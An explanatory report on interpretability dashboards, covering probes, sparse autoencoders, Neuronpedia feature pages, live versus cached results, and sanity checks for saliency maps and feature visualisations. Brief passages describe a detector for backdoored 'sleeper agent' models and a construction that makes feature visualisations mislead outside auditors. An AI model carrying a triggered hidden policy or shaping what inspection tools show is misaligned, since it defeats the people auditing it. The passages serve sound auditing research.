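# Interactive dashboards for inspecting model internals: how to show uncertainty, failure conditions and whether a result is frozen or live

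## What a dashboard of model internals shows and what it leaves out

An interpretability dashboard is an interface, usually a web page, that shows what happens inside a neural network while it processes an input. A chatbot normally shows only its reply, but a dashboard also shows information about the steps before it, such as a grid of words for each stage of processing, a list of active concepts, or a percentage beside a label. In this report, a *reading* is any value, label, picture or text of this kind.

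Tools for inspecting model internals exist because nobody writes a language model's inner workings by hand. Engineers choose a training procedure, which sets the model's billions of numerical weights. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

Researchers use dashboards to decide which hypotheses to test in a proper experiment. In *LM Transparency Tool*, Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) present a dashboard of that name and suggest using it to look for components that amplify a bias, or to check whether a model calculates the answer to a sum or has memorised it. Auditors have to decide whether a model encodes sensitive information and whether to investigate further. Students form an idea of how a model produces text, and ordinary chatbot users decide how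 much to rely on a reply.

### From text to the next token

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For example, the open-weight model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model then converts each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The largest Llama-3.1 model has 126 layers. An *activation* is the vector at one layer and one token position.

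Each layer does two things. An attention step carries information between positions, but only forwards: the vector at the fifth token can draw on the first four tokens and never on the sixth. A second step, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), transforms the vector at each position on its own. Neither step replaces the vector; each adds something to it. With $h_0$ for the starting vectors and $h_\ell$ for the activations after layer $\ell$, and leaving aside a rescaling step, the result is a running total:

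$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Researchers call this total the *residual stream*. After the last layer, a matrix $W_U$ (the *unembedding*) turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next token. The model computes a prediction at every position of the input, not just the last, so a dashboard can draw on a grid of activations with layers along one side and token positions along the other.

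### Features, the logit lens and probes

An activation is a long row of unlabelled numbers. The numbers are hard to interpret one at a time because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for *features*, which are directions in the space of activations, each meant to stand for one concept. A direction is a fixed pattern of numbers, and a feature is active to the extent that the activation contains that pattern.

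The usual way to find features is a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the pattern for feature $i$, and $f_i$ is how strongly it is present, which is zero for almost every feature. Even a complete list of active features omits part of the state, because the rewritten activation does not fully match the original. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used a public SAE with 16,384 features and measured an average cosine similarity of 0.89 between the two, where 1 would mean that both point the same way. The words beside a feature describe the state even less directly, since they are often another language model's summary of texts on which the feature was active.

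The *logit lens* applies the model's own output step early, so it needs no second network. It computes $W_U h_\ell$ at an intermediate layer and lists the tokens with the highest scores. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a twelve-layer model processes the sequence A B C A B, and the token C might enter the top twenty at layer 6 and rank first by the final layer. However, $W_U$ fits the vectors of the last layer, while earlier layers may arrange the same information differently, and early readouts often look unrelated to the text. Lincroft and colleagues add that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear among the top tokens.

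A *probe* is a small classifier that somebody trains to predict one chosen property from activations. Take an invented example. The makers of a dashboard want it to show whether a prompt is about medicine. They collect 2,000 English prompts, half of them medical, and record the model's activation at layer 20 on the last token of each. They then fit a vector of weights $w$ and an offset $b$ that separate the two groups. For a new prompt the probe computes a score and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

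$$s = w \cdot h + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

A viewer types "Can I take ibuprofen with a blood thinner?" The score is 1.73, and a panel next to the chat shows "This prompt is about medicine: 0.85".

### Observing a state and intervening on it

All of these methods compute something from a copy of the activation, without affecting the model. They can show that information is present, in the sense that a suitable method can extract it. They cannot show that the model uses the information, because an activation can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Even high accuracy is not evidence of use. The medicine probe is trained on activations and human labels, without the model's answers, so its success cannot establish how the model produces those answers. *Before the Choice* (2026) credits Ravichander and colleagues with showing in 2021 that probes can reach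 high accuracy even for properties that a model does not need for its task.

To test for use, someone has to change the activation and watch the output. For the medicine probe the change could be a subtraction. *Amnesic probing*, a method of Elazar and colleagues from 2021, removes whatever part of the activation lies along the probe's direction and lets the model continue from what remains:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

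After the subtraction, $w \cdot \tilde{h} = 0$, so the probe returns the same score for every prompt. Since a property can lie along several directions, the full procedure fits a new probe to what is left and repeats the removal. If the model's answer about ibuprofen now lacks its warning about bleeding, the model was relying on something the procedure removed, though a clumsy removal can also take out other information. If the answer stays the same, we can learn less from the result, because the model may store the information elsewhere or reach the answer in another way.

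Experiments have found that probes can recover information from activations that don't affect the model's answer, and can do poorly on activations that do. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer, which processes image patches much as a language model processes tokens. They trained it to count black shapes until it made no errors on test images. In the final layers, probes on the patches that contained a shape recovered the total count with more than 90% accuracy, yet swapping in activations from an image with a different count left the model's answer unchanged. In the middle layers, the probes did poorly, but the same swap changed the model's answer from 1 to 2. Huang and Chang confirmed the pattern on 20 pairs of images. Counting shapes is a toy task, but the correct count is never in doubt.

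Tiwari and colleagues found something similar in a language model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They took an existing probe for truthfulness, instructed the model to answer factual statements wrongly, and ranked SAE features both by how closely each aligned with the probe's weights and by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to it. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features. Deleting features on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting features found only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. When the researchers ranked features on one half of the statements and tested deletions on the other half, the gap narrowed, with shared features flipping 12% and probe-only features 8.5%, both still well above the 1% for random features. The features most closely aligned with the probe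 therefore had some influence on the answers, but their rank on the probe's list was a poor predictor of how much.

Observation is still useful. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues built a simple linear detector for "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger in the prompt sets off a hidden harmful policy. The detector separated triggered from ordinary inputs with a score above 99% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. Raising an alarm only requires that the information be present. Barez and colleagues therefore accept probes for early detection and for auditing what sensitive information a model encodes, but they reject conclusions about a model's safety that rest on probing results. An auditor may reasonably send a prompt for review because a probe responds to it, but the lack of a response does not justify clearing the model, since the information may be encoded in a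 form the probe cannot detect.

### What 0.85 does not tell the viewer

Even a viewer who does not care about causes cannot tell from the medicine panel's number alone whether the prompt is about medicine.

The formula for $p$ returns a number between 0 and 1 for any input, so a score of 0.85 may not be the actual probability that a prompt is medical. The score is calibrated if about 85 in every 100 prompts that receive it are medical, which can only be checked against labelled prompts. If the makers had collected a different 2,000 prompts, the same question about ibuprofen might have scored 0.78 or 0.91. A confidence interval would give the viewer some idea of that spread.

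The dashboard also shows no null baseline for the 0.85. Even in a network with random weights, the word "ibuprofen" enters as a distinctive vector, so a probe fitted to an untrained copy of the model might also score highly. If that baseline were 0.80, the displayed 0.85 would be weak evidence that the model had learned anything about medicine.

The probe is also unsuitable for some prompts. Its makers used only English prompts, so they have not checked it on questions in Polish. If most of their medical prompts were questions and most of the others were instructions, the probe may respond to the form of a question. Barez and colleagues note more generally that a probe can pick up something that merely correlates with the target, as word frequency correlates with part of speech, and that a probe with enough capacity can score well by fitting noise. The panel still displays a score to two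 decimal places in all these cases, so the user cannot see the failure on the screen.

The viewer also cannot tell when the tool computed the number, or from which text and which version of the model.

### Live, cached, precomputed and frozen results

A *live* result is a reading that the tool computes on request from the viewer's own input. If the medicine panel is live, 0.85 is the reading for the sentence about ibuprofen that the viewer just typed.

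A *cached* result is one that the tool computed live once, on request, and now serves from a stored copy. Neuronpedia, a public site with dashboards for the features of many models, caches the results of searches and of steering runs, in which a user alters a model's activations to change its behaviour. Its stated reason is that recomputing a result would add about ten seconds to a page's loading time, and much more when its processors are busy. It does not cache one-off tests of a single feature, which take little computing. A cached score of 0.85 may still be valid, but a colleague who opens a shared link next month could see it after the makers have retrained the probe, with no sign that the current version would give a different score.

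A *precomputed* result is one that the dashboard's makers computed in advance, on inputs they chose. One Neuronpedia page for a feature of the model Gemma-3-27B-IT lists 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens each as the basis of its dashboard, and names the data set. A precomputed 0.85 on the medicine panel would apply to a sample prompt that the makers had picked, perhaps because it worked well, and would not show how the probe handles a prompt that a viewer types.

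A *frozen* result is a stored result tied to a fixed version of the model, data and code, so it does not change when the tool does. Numbers in a published paper should be frozen because other people need to check them. *Traceable by Design* (2026) describes a dashboard that records much of the information a frozen result needs, although it displays what a language model extracted from responses to an EU consultation, not the model's internals. Its sidebar lists the model's name, the schema version, the generation settings, and the run's start and finish times. Viewers can switch between several labelled runs to compare model versions.

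Tools mix these states, sometimes on one screen. A visitor who types a sentence into a feature page sees live activation values under a label generated long before. Terms also vary. Tufanov and colleagues write that their tool "precomputes" the routes that information takes through the model, but it does this in a single pass for the sentence the user has selected, before the user clicks on a token. If the user typed that sentence, the routes are live as defined above. The same tool computes its logit lens readouts only when the user clicks, and it keeps a cache for repeated queries.

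The word "frozen" has a second meaning that can cause confusion. Engineers call weights frozen when they leave some or all of a model's weights unchanged during training, for instance when they adapt a finished model to a new task by updating only its last few layers. This has no bearing on when a reading was computed. Training the medicine probe changed only $w$ and $b$ and left the model's weights frozen, but the probe's reading of a newly typed prompt is still live.

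## Stored examples and live tests on Neuronpedia's feature pages

A feature page on Neuronpedia combines precomputed and live readings. The engineer Johnny Lin started the site in 2023, and it now lets users search 50 million features and other vectors. One of them is feature 6283, from a dictionary of 32,768 features that the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University trained on layer 17 activations from Llama-3.1-8B.

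### The panels of one feature page

Neuronpedia shows a feature's explanation at the top of its page. For feature 6283, the explanation is "phrases related to testing and experimentation in various contexts". Small type underneath gives the method, the language model that wrote the explanation (GPT-4o-mini) and the account that triggered the request ("@bot"), but no date. This explanation is precomputed, but visitors can click a button to order a new one, which becomes a cached result once the site stores it. According to *SAE Features*, Neuronpedia's guide to the site, visitors can also write explanations themselves and vote on them. The small type is therefore the viewer's main clue to where an explanation came from.

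Some explanations have a score of up to 100. The usual method comes from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a project of 2023. GPT-4 first reads passages in which every token carries the neuron's activation, and writes a short explanation. In a second step the model sees only the explanation and some text, and guesses the activation on each token. The score is then the correlation between the guesses $\hat{a}$ and the true activations $a$:

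$$\text{score} = \text{corr}(\hat{a}, a)$$

Neuronpedia's score measures how well a model's guesses, based on the explanation, correlate with the true values, so a score of 60 does not mean the explanation has a 60% chance of being right. Correlation ignores scale, so guesses that are all half the true value still get the top score. The score also depends on how well the guessing model applies the explanation, and a weak model can give a good explanation a low score. Clicking the score shows how the site computed it.

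The main panel lists top activating examples, the passages where the feature reached its highest values. They are precomputed and usually serve as the explainer's input, so an error in their selection carries over into the explanation.

Another panel lists the tokens that the feature promotes and suppresses. The site computes this list from weights alone, by applying the model's unembedding matrix to the feature's direction, $W_U d_i$. For feature 6283, the highest values belong to "gauge" (0.22) and "test" (0.19), and the lowest to "kus" (−0.17). These values are changes to each token's score per unit of activation, not probabilities. If the feature has an activation of 5, it adds $5 \times 0.22 = 1.1$ to the score for "gauge", which multiplies that token's odds against an unaffected token by $e^{1.1}$, or about 3. This calculation leaves out the final rescaling and the effects of later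 layers. "Familiar" and "before" are also among the promoted tokens, although neither obviously fits a label about testing. The panel may not match the label because the label summarises the text that activates the feature, not the feature's effect on the output.

Activation density is the share of tokens on which the feature is active, which is 0.239% for this feature. The configuration panel shows that the stored readings come from 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, taken from a public collection of web text called SlimPajama. If the density comes from the same prompts, the feature was active on roughly 7,500 of about 3.1 million tokens. The Gemma-3-27B-IT page described earlier uses about 122 million tokens. A feature that fires once in a million tokens would have about three examples on the Llama page and more than a hundred on the Gemma page, but both pages would present them in the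 same kind of list. The 128-token prompts also cannot reveal behaviour that depends on something several hundred tokens earlier, although OpenMOSS trained the Llama dictionary on passages of 1,024 tokens.

Only the test box is live. When a visitor types a sentence such as "The nurse will test your blood sugar", the server runs the model and the page shows the feature's activation on each token.

| Panel | State | Information about its origin | Outdated after a change of |
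|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Precomputed, or cached if a visitor ordered it | Method, explainer model, account | Model or dictionary |
| Score | Precomputed or cached | Details on click | Explanation, model or dictionary |
| Top examples | Precomputed | Data set, number and length of prompts | Model or dictionary |
| Promoted and suppressed tokens | Precomputed | Names of model and dictionary | Model or dictionary |
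| Activation density | Precomputed | As for top examples | Model, dictionary or data set |
| Test box | Live | The viewer's own text | Does not apply |

The page gives a careful viewer most of the information needed to work out the second column, but the viewer has to know that "Prompts (Dashboard)" refers to the texts behind the stored panels and doesn't apply to the test box.

### What the site stores and what goes stale

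According to Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025), the site stores activation data from visitors' searches and steering runs but not from one-off tests. When someone shares a search with a colleague, both therefore see the same stored numbers. If they instead send a sentence to paste into a test box, the colleague gets a fresh computation, which is better evidence that the result can be repeated.

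The address of each Neuronpedia feature page combines the model, the dictionary and the feature's number, so a retrained dictionary gets new pages and the old ones can stay as they were. This helps keep readers from confusing the stored panels of different dictionaries. Feature numbers are arbitrary, so feature 6283 in a new dictionary would have no relation to feature 6283 in the old one, even for the same layer of the same model.

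The identifier, however, does not specify a version of the explanation. The label can change while the address stays the same, so if a paper cites the page for a feature about "testing", its readers may later find a different description there. The examples, density and promoted tokens would still be valid, but the old score would apply to a phrase no longer shown. Searches by meaning would also change, because they compare the visitor's query with the explanation text. In a stored search, the labels could be newer than the activation values beside them, since the policy mentions only saving activations.

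A change of model is harder to spot when it happens outside the site. Suppose a company fine-tunes Llama-3.1-8B on customer service conversations and keeps using the base model's dictionary. The software will still return feature values, and Neuronpedia will still supply a label for each. But the examples behind those labels show how the features behaved in the base model, and nobody has checked that the features behave the same way after fine-tuning.

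Replacing explanations has become cheap enough to do routinely. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. At the Llama rate, new explanations for 50 million features would cost around $43,000. Explanations will probably change more often as a result, which strengthens the case for dating them.

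### Why top examples mislead

Top examples come from the high end of a feature's activation range. Suppose, as an invented breakdown, that the 7,500 tokens on which feature 6283 was active fall into three groups. The activation is about 10 on 100 tokens, all in passages about laboratory experiments; about 4 on 1,400 tokens, in passages about school exams and software tests; and about 1 on the remaining 6,000, in passages with no clear theme. An explainer that reads the sixteen strongest passages will write "laboratory experiments", which correctly describes all sixteen but only about 1% of the tokens on which the feature is active.

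A feature contributes more to the residual stream when its activation is stronger, and weak activations may well be noise. In the invented case, though, the strongest group supplies only 1,000 of the 12,600 total units of activation, or 8%. Finding out whether the other 92% affects the model's output requires an experiment, because a list of top examples doesn't show this.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues demonstrated the problem in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They collected the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in each of four data sets: questions from Quora, a question-answering collection, Wikipedia and a corpus of books. Within one data set, a neuron often seemed to encode a single, simple concept, but its top sentences in the next data set suggested a different, equally clear one. Combinations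 of neurons produced the same illusion.

Bolukbasi and colleagues traced it to two causes. Each data set covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences, and BERT places similar sentences close together in its activation space. The sentences at the far end of a direction therefore tend to resemble one another, and a reader will find a theme in them whether or not the direction represents one. They recommended testing any interpretation on several data sets.

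The illusion seen in BERT has since appeared with SAE features. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how researchers took one feature to mean "God" and later saw that such features might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection. The configuration panel for feature 6283 lists a single data set for its examples, so a viewer cannot use the page's stored contents to rule out the illusion.

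### Sampling more widely and testing new text

The simplest remedy is to sample the whole range of activation values. A dashboard's makers can divide the range into bands, draw random passages from each, and add passages where the feature stayed at zero. In the invented case, a viewer would then see the school exams and the unclear remainder, and could decide that "laboratory experiments" fits only the top band. Neuronpedia partly does this. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the site supplies sample texts at different activation thresholds.

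A wider sample may also show that one phrase is not enough to describe a feature. On Neuronpedia, the explanation for one feature of the model Qwen3-32B is "camouflage, factual, pseudocode examples, fiber bundle", which reads like four separate labels. *NeuronScope* (2026) treats the usual single-summary format as the problem. Its system uses several language model agents to split a neuron's behaviour into separate meanings and revise each one against the measured activations.

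New text provides a stronger test of an explanation, because the explanation predicts how the neuron will respond to it. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) describes two kinds of check, one observational and one experimental. For the explanation "years between 2000 and 2003", the observational check tests which strings activate the neuron, including years just outside the range, and how closely they match the explanation. The experimental check gives the model prompts of the form "The year after 2001 is", swaps in the neuron's value from a prompt with another year, and tests whether the answer changes accordingly. A neuron can pass the first check and fail the second because, as explained earlier, a model can hold information that it does not use.

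Neuronpedia's developers added the test box because they knew that top examples can mislead. Its usefulness depends on what people type. A visitor who believes the label will naturally try sentences about experiments, see the tokens activate and take this as confirmation. Sentences chosen to break the label test it better. OpenAI found that explanations scored better when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples and then revised its explanation in light of their activations. A dashboard could offer such counterexamples beside the box.

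ConceptViz, by Li and colleagues, is one of two research tools that give users more support than an empty text box. The user names a concept, and ConceptViz looks for matching features in the model Gemma-2-2B. The user can then enter custom text and see the activation on each token. If the expected feature does not respond, the tool recommends others with similar activation patterns. The user can also steer the model with the feature and read the altered output. ConceptViz takes its stored examples and explanations from Neuronpedia, so a poor label there may keep it from finding the right feature.

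SAEfarer is for models that sort texts into categories. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) applies it to a model that files news articles under World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech. Besides examples and a test box, each feature has a confusion matrix, a table that compares the model's predicted categories with the correct ones for every article in which the feature fired. Users can ask for the features most associated with a particular error, such as labeling science articles as business, which ties those features to something users can verify. But the matrix only records which features accompany an error, and SAEfarer has no equivalent of ConceptViz's steering to show that a feature contributes to it.

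Kerrigan and colleagues tried SAEfarer with five PhD students, and the trial exposed a weakness of test boxes in general. The example panel shows the most active token with a few words on either side. When a user copies that snippet into the box, the token's activation may differ from the stored value because words outside the snippet affected the original reading. The user could easily conclude that the label is wrong when the missing context caused the mismatch. The students often asked to see the whole article. A button that loads the full stored passage into the test box would fix this problem and show whether the live model still reproduces the stored number.

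### From 1.7% to 70% of neurons

Judgements about whole models depend on the same choices of examples, explainer and standard. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, published an essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. According to the Hindustan Times's account of the essay, Cammarata had managed to interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, in 2023, when he worked at OpenAI. Using current AI tools, he now judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model have one main meaning.

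Sampling error cannot explain a gap of that size. For 70% of 500 neurons, the 95% confidence interval is

$$0.70 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{500}} \approx 0.70 \pm 0.04$$

or 66% to 74%. This interval covers only the luck of which neurons entered the sample. It says nothing about whether another judge would call the same neurons clear.

The two percentages measure different things. OpenAI's 2023 project tested whether GPT-4 could write a short explanation that scored well on a neuron's strongest activations. It found just over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, about 0.3% of the total, so the 1.7% presumably reflects a lower threshold. The new audit tests whether a neuron has one main meaning. If a neuron had a single meaning that GPT-4 could not put into words, the same neuron would count as a failure in 2023 and a success in 2026.

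Some commentary makes an even looser comparison, between the 1.7% and a figure of about 90% from a preliminary audit of the much newer Qwen3-32B. Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, objects that this was not an "apples-to-apples jump". The models differ, and the Qwen audit counts "neuron poles", the positive and negative ends of a neuron's range taken separately, rather than whole neurons. If a neuron's two ends have clear but unrelated meanings, counting poles gives two successes, while counting neurons might give one failure.

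The audit's standard for a single-meaning neuron, which allows a main job with small related offshoots, is also in dispute. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's definition is too loose and still sees mixed meanings in several of its examples, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. In support of the essay, Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes a hypothetical neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin, among other things, and explains that Italy manufactures them all. A loose standard matters here because a clever enough reader can find a link in many lists. The description is credible only if it predicts new cases, for instance if the neuron responds to Italian ceramic tiles but not Spanish ones.

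Cammarata could still be right. He argues that poor tools and poor explanations caused much of the apparent confusion, so his theory predicts a higher figure from better tools. OpenAI observed in 2023 that average scores rose with the ability of the explaining model, and that GPT-4 still explained neurons less well than people did. Someone could separate the effect of better tools from that of a softer standard by taking the same 500 neurons and scoring the old explanations by the new standard and the new explanations by the old one. The audit also needs a null baseline, because automatic explainers can write plausible labels even for networks that have learned nothing. The same tools could judge lists assembled at random from different neurons. If 30% of the random lists passed as having one main meaning, 70% would be a much less impressive result.

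### How a viewing tool can change the conclusion

Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, a 2014 image recognition model. The neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, so articles such as those on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread cite it as a standard case of mixed meanings. Cammarata now describes it as a detector of V shapes.

Researchers had studied the neuron partly through feature visualisation, in which software starts from noise and adjusts an image step by step to raise the neuron's activation. Leiphone's *推翻一切！* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press, recounts why he distrusts the early pictures. The training images included many cats and dogs, and the software could raise the activation by adding whiskers and fur, even though these weren't what the neuron mainly detected. His team constrained the software to stay close to the way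 real images activate the neuron, and also looked at what suppresses it. Flames, fox faces and V-shaped jets of water activated the neuron, and round shapes suppressed it.

The network's weights were the same throughout, and only the display had changed. Someone looking at the old pictures would reasonably conclude that the neuron responds to two categories, one of animals and one of machines, while someone looking at the new ones would see geometry. The new description also does better on cases that could have contradicted it. The neuron fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face, which we wouldn't expect from an animal detector. The new description may need correcting too, though. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, an aggregator's summary, mentions a revision of 30 October in which Cammarata clarifies that the neuron still detects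 cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

His argument also applies to Neuronpedia's dictionaries, because an SAE is a viewing tool too. Leiphone reports his finding that SAE features responded several times more broadly than the original neurons, which would mean that the dictionary had added some of the confusion it was supposed to remove. That claim rests on press accounts of one researcher's work, written when the technical companion paper had not yet appeared. Even if the claim held up, Nanda's more general doubt would remain. According to the Hindustan Times, he doubts that understanding some of what a neuron does can guarantee a complete picture, since the neuron may play another part in combination with others.

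### Maps of features

With tens of thousands of features in a dictionary, nobody can read every page, and several tools therefore draw a map on which each dot is a feature. Most use UMAP, a method that places points from a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions on a flat surface. It first finds each point's nearest neighbours and gives the link from point $i$ to neighbour $j$ a weight:

$$p_{j|i} = \exp\left(-\frac{\max(0,\; d_{ij} - \rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

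Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the two points, and $\rho_i$ is the distance from $i$ to its closest neighbour. The software chooses $\sigma_i$ so that every point's weights add up to the same total. It then arranges the dots by pulling strongly linked ones together and pushing others apart.

In the formula, $d_{ij} = \rho_i$ for the closest neighbour, so its weight is always 1, however far away it is. An isolated feature therefore gets a full-strength link to whatever lies closest and may end up inside a cluster. Because every point has the same total weight, a tight group and a loose one can look equally dense. Two dots side by side are probably related, but the width of the gap between two clusters is weak evidence of how different they are, and a different setting or random starting point can move the clusters.

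The sharpest published criticism of such maps comes from biology, where researchers use them to sort cells by gene activity. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (2023), Chari and Pachter argued that the maps are too distorted to draw conclusions from. They arranged cell data in the outline of an elephant and showed that, on their measures of distance, it preserved the original structure about as well as the usual maps. Lause, Berens and Kobak replied in 2024 that those measures didn't suit the method's purpose. When they measured how many of a cell's true neighbours stay near it on the map, UMAP and similar methods did far better than the elephant. The two sides disagree more about how the maps should be used than about the facts. Lause, Berens and Kobak defend using them to find neighbourhoods and clusters, but not to compare distances across the map.

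Features that are close together on a map may be similar, but it is best to check this in the original space. Neuronpedia's feature pages have a panel for this, which ranks features by the cosine similarity of their directions. If a neighbour on the map is not near the top of that list, the map may have misplaced it or may use a different kind of data.

In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) criticise single-level maps such as Neuronpedia's as too cluttered for discovery. They present a map of 36,864 features from the small model SmolLM2, with several levels that a user can open up region by region. GPT-5-mini wrote an explanation of each feature after reading sixteen top examples, and another model turned that explanation into a vector, which determines the position of the feature's dot. Two features are therefore neighbours if their explanations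 have similar wording, even if their directions in the model are unrelated. Marcílio-Jr and Eler also suggest treating dots far from any dense group as candidates for rare concepts. This is a sensible way to choose what to read first, but it relies on the distances that UMAP preserves least well.

An error in the explanations can create a separate region on the map. The prompt for GPT-5-mini marked each active token with double angle brackets. Several explanations mention such brackets, including one about short tokens "highlighted with double-angle-bracket markup", and the researchers list bracketed placeholders among the concepts they found in one cluster. The explainer probably sometimes treated the prompt's markup as part of the text, and the map then grouped the affected features as if the model had learned a concept. It is also possible, though less likely, that the text collection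 contains many of these brackets.

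## Explanations drawn from untrained networks

To test whether a tool's reading depends on what a network has learned, researchers can run the same tool on an untrained network. If the two results look alike, the reading probably comes from something else, such as the input, the architecture or the tool itself. This check became well known through a test of saliency maps, which are supposed to mark the parts of an image that matter most to a model's answer.

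### Saliency maps of a randomised network

The simplest saliency map shows a gradient. For each pixel, the software calculates how much the score for a class, such as "junco" (a small bird), would change if the pixel changed slightly, then draws pixels with larger values more brightly. Other methods alter this calculation to get cleaner pictures. Guided backpropagation sets negative values to zero as it works back through the network. Gradient-times-input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value. Integrated gradients does much the same, but with the gradient averaged over a series of faded copies of the image. GradCAM uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer, which gives a coarser map.

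In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of Inception v3, a trained image classifier, with random ones, block by block from the output to the input, recomputing its saliency maps after each step. By the end the network could no longer recognise anything, so any map that reflected its learning should have changed completely. The gradient and GradCAM maps did change, but guided backpropagation, alone or combined with GradCAM, produced almost the same maps throughout. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects without any training.

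With integrated gradients and gradient-times-input, the bird's shape stayed visible after several blocks had become random, but the signs of the values, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the class, lost their correlation with the original almost at once. The shape survives because both methods multiply the gradient by the input. In an image of a handwritten digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so the product there is zero whatever the gradient is. The map will look like the digit even if the gradients are pure noise, and a viewer who sees only brightness could easily mistake it for an explanation.

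Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the training labels instead of randomising the weights. They trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, though the networks did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a digit as evidence for the answer. If a map of a CT scan stayed the same after a network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map could not explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

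Later work questioned how much a failed test proves. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result depends on the images, because a good map and a meaningless one may both highlight the same object when a picture contains only one. Its experiments therefore used images with several objects, and trained one model to name the digit and another to name the shape. On these tasks, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that the outcome may depend on how the new weights are chosen. A failed test therefore shows that a method ignored the weights on certain images and under one kind of randomisation. This is still a good reason to distrust the method's maps of similar images until someone has tried it on a task with a known answer.

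### Feature visualisations that show the wrong thing

Feature visualisation starts with an image of noise and adjusts it until a unit responds strongly. The early pictures of Cammarata's cat-and-car neuron were made this way. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built networks in which these pictures are unrelated to how the network processes photographs.

Their method relies on the fact that the synthetic images look very different from photographs. In the network Inception-V1, they took a unit $F$ that responds to feathers and a unit $D$ that responds to doughnuts. They added a small classifier $E$, which returns 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image, and three units that combine the signals, with $k$ a very large number:

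$$B = \max(0,\; D - kE), \qquad C = \max(0,\; F - k(1 - E)), \qquad A = B + C$$

For a photograph, $E = 1$, so $B$ is zero, $A$ equals $F$, and the new unit responds to feathers. During feature visualisation, $E = 0$, so $C$ is zero, $A$ equals $D$, and the software draws a doughnut. The researchers gave every unit in the last layer a wrong picture in this way, and the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With another method, they made all 512 units in one layer of a different network, ResNet-50, produce nearly the same picture without reducing its accuracy.

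Only someone with access to the weights can do this, so the risk is greatest for an outside auditor inspecting a network that somebody else controls. To see whether ordinary networks have a similar problem, Geirhos and colleagues compared how an unmodified Inception-V1 processes visualisations and photographs. If the visualisation for "cat" shows what the network responds to in cats, it should activate roughly the same units as cat photographs do. In the first two thirds of the layers, its activations resembled those for cat photographs about as little as those for photographs of other classes, and the similarity rose only in the last third. This supports Cammarata's distrust of the early pictures, which came from the same network. However, the check covered only visualisations of last-layer units, each of which stands for a known class.

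Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what feature visualisation can guarantee. The method searches for the inputs that produce a unit's highest and lowest activations. If a unit's activation can be anything from 0 to 10, someone who always guesses 5 for a new image will never be wrong by more than 5, and knowing the two extreme images perfectly does not guarantee a smaller error. This is a worst-case result. The pictures may be more informative about typical images, but viewers cannot tell when from the pictures alone. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisations to form hypotheses and not to confirm them.

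### A dead salmon and an untrained language model

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. An analysis that was standard at the time found areas of its brain where the signal appeared to predict the emotional content.

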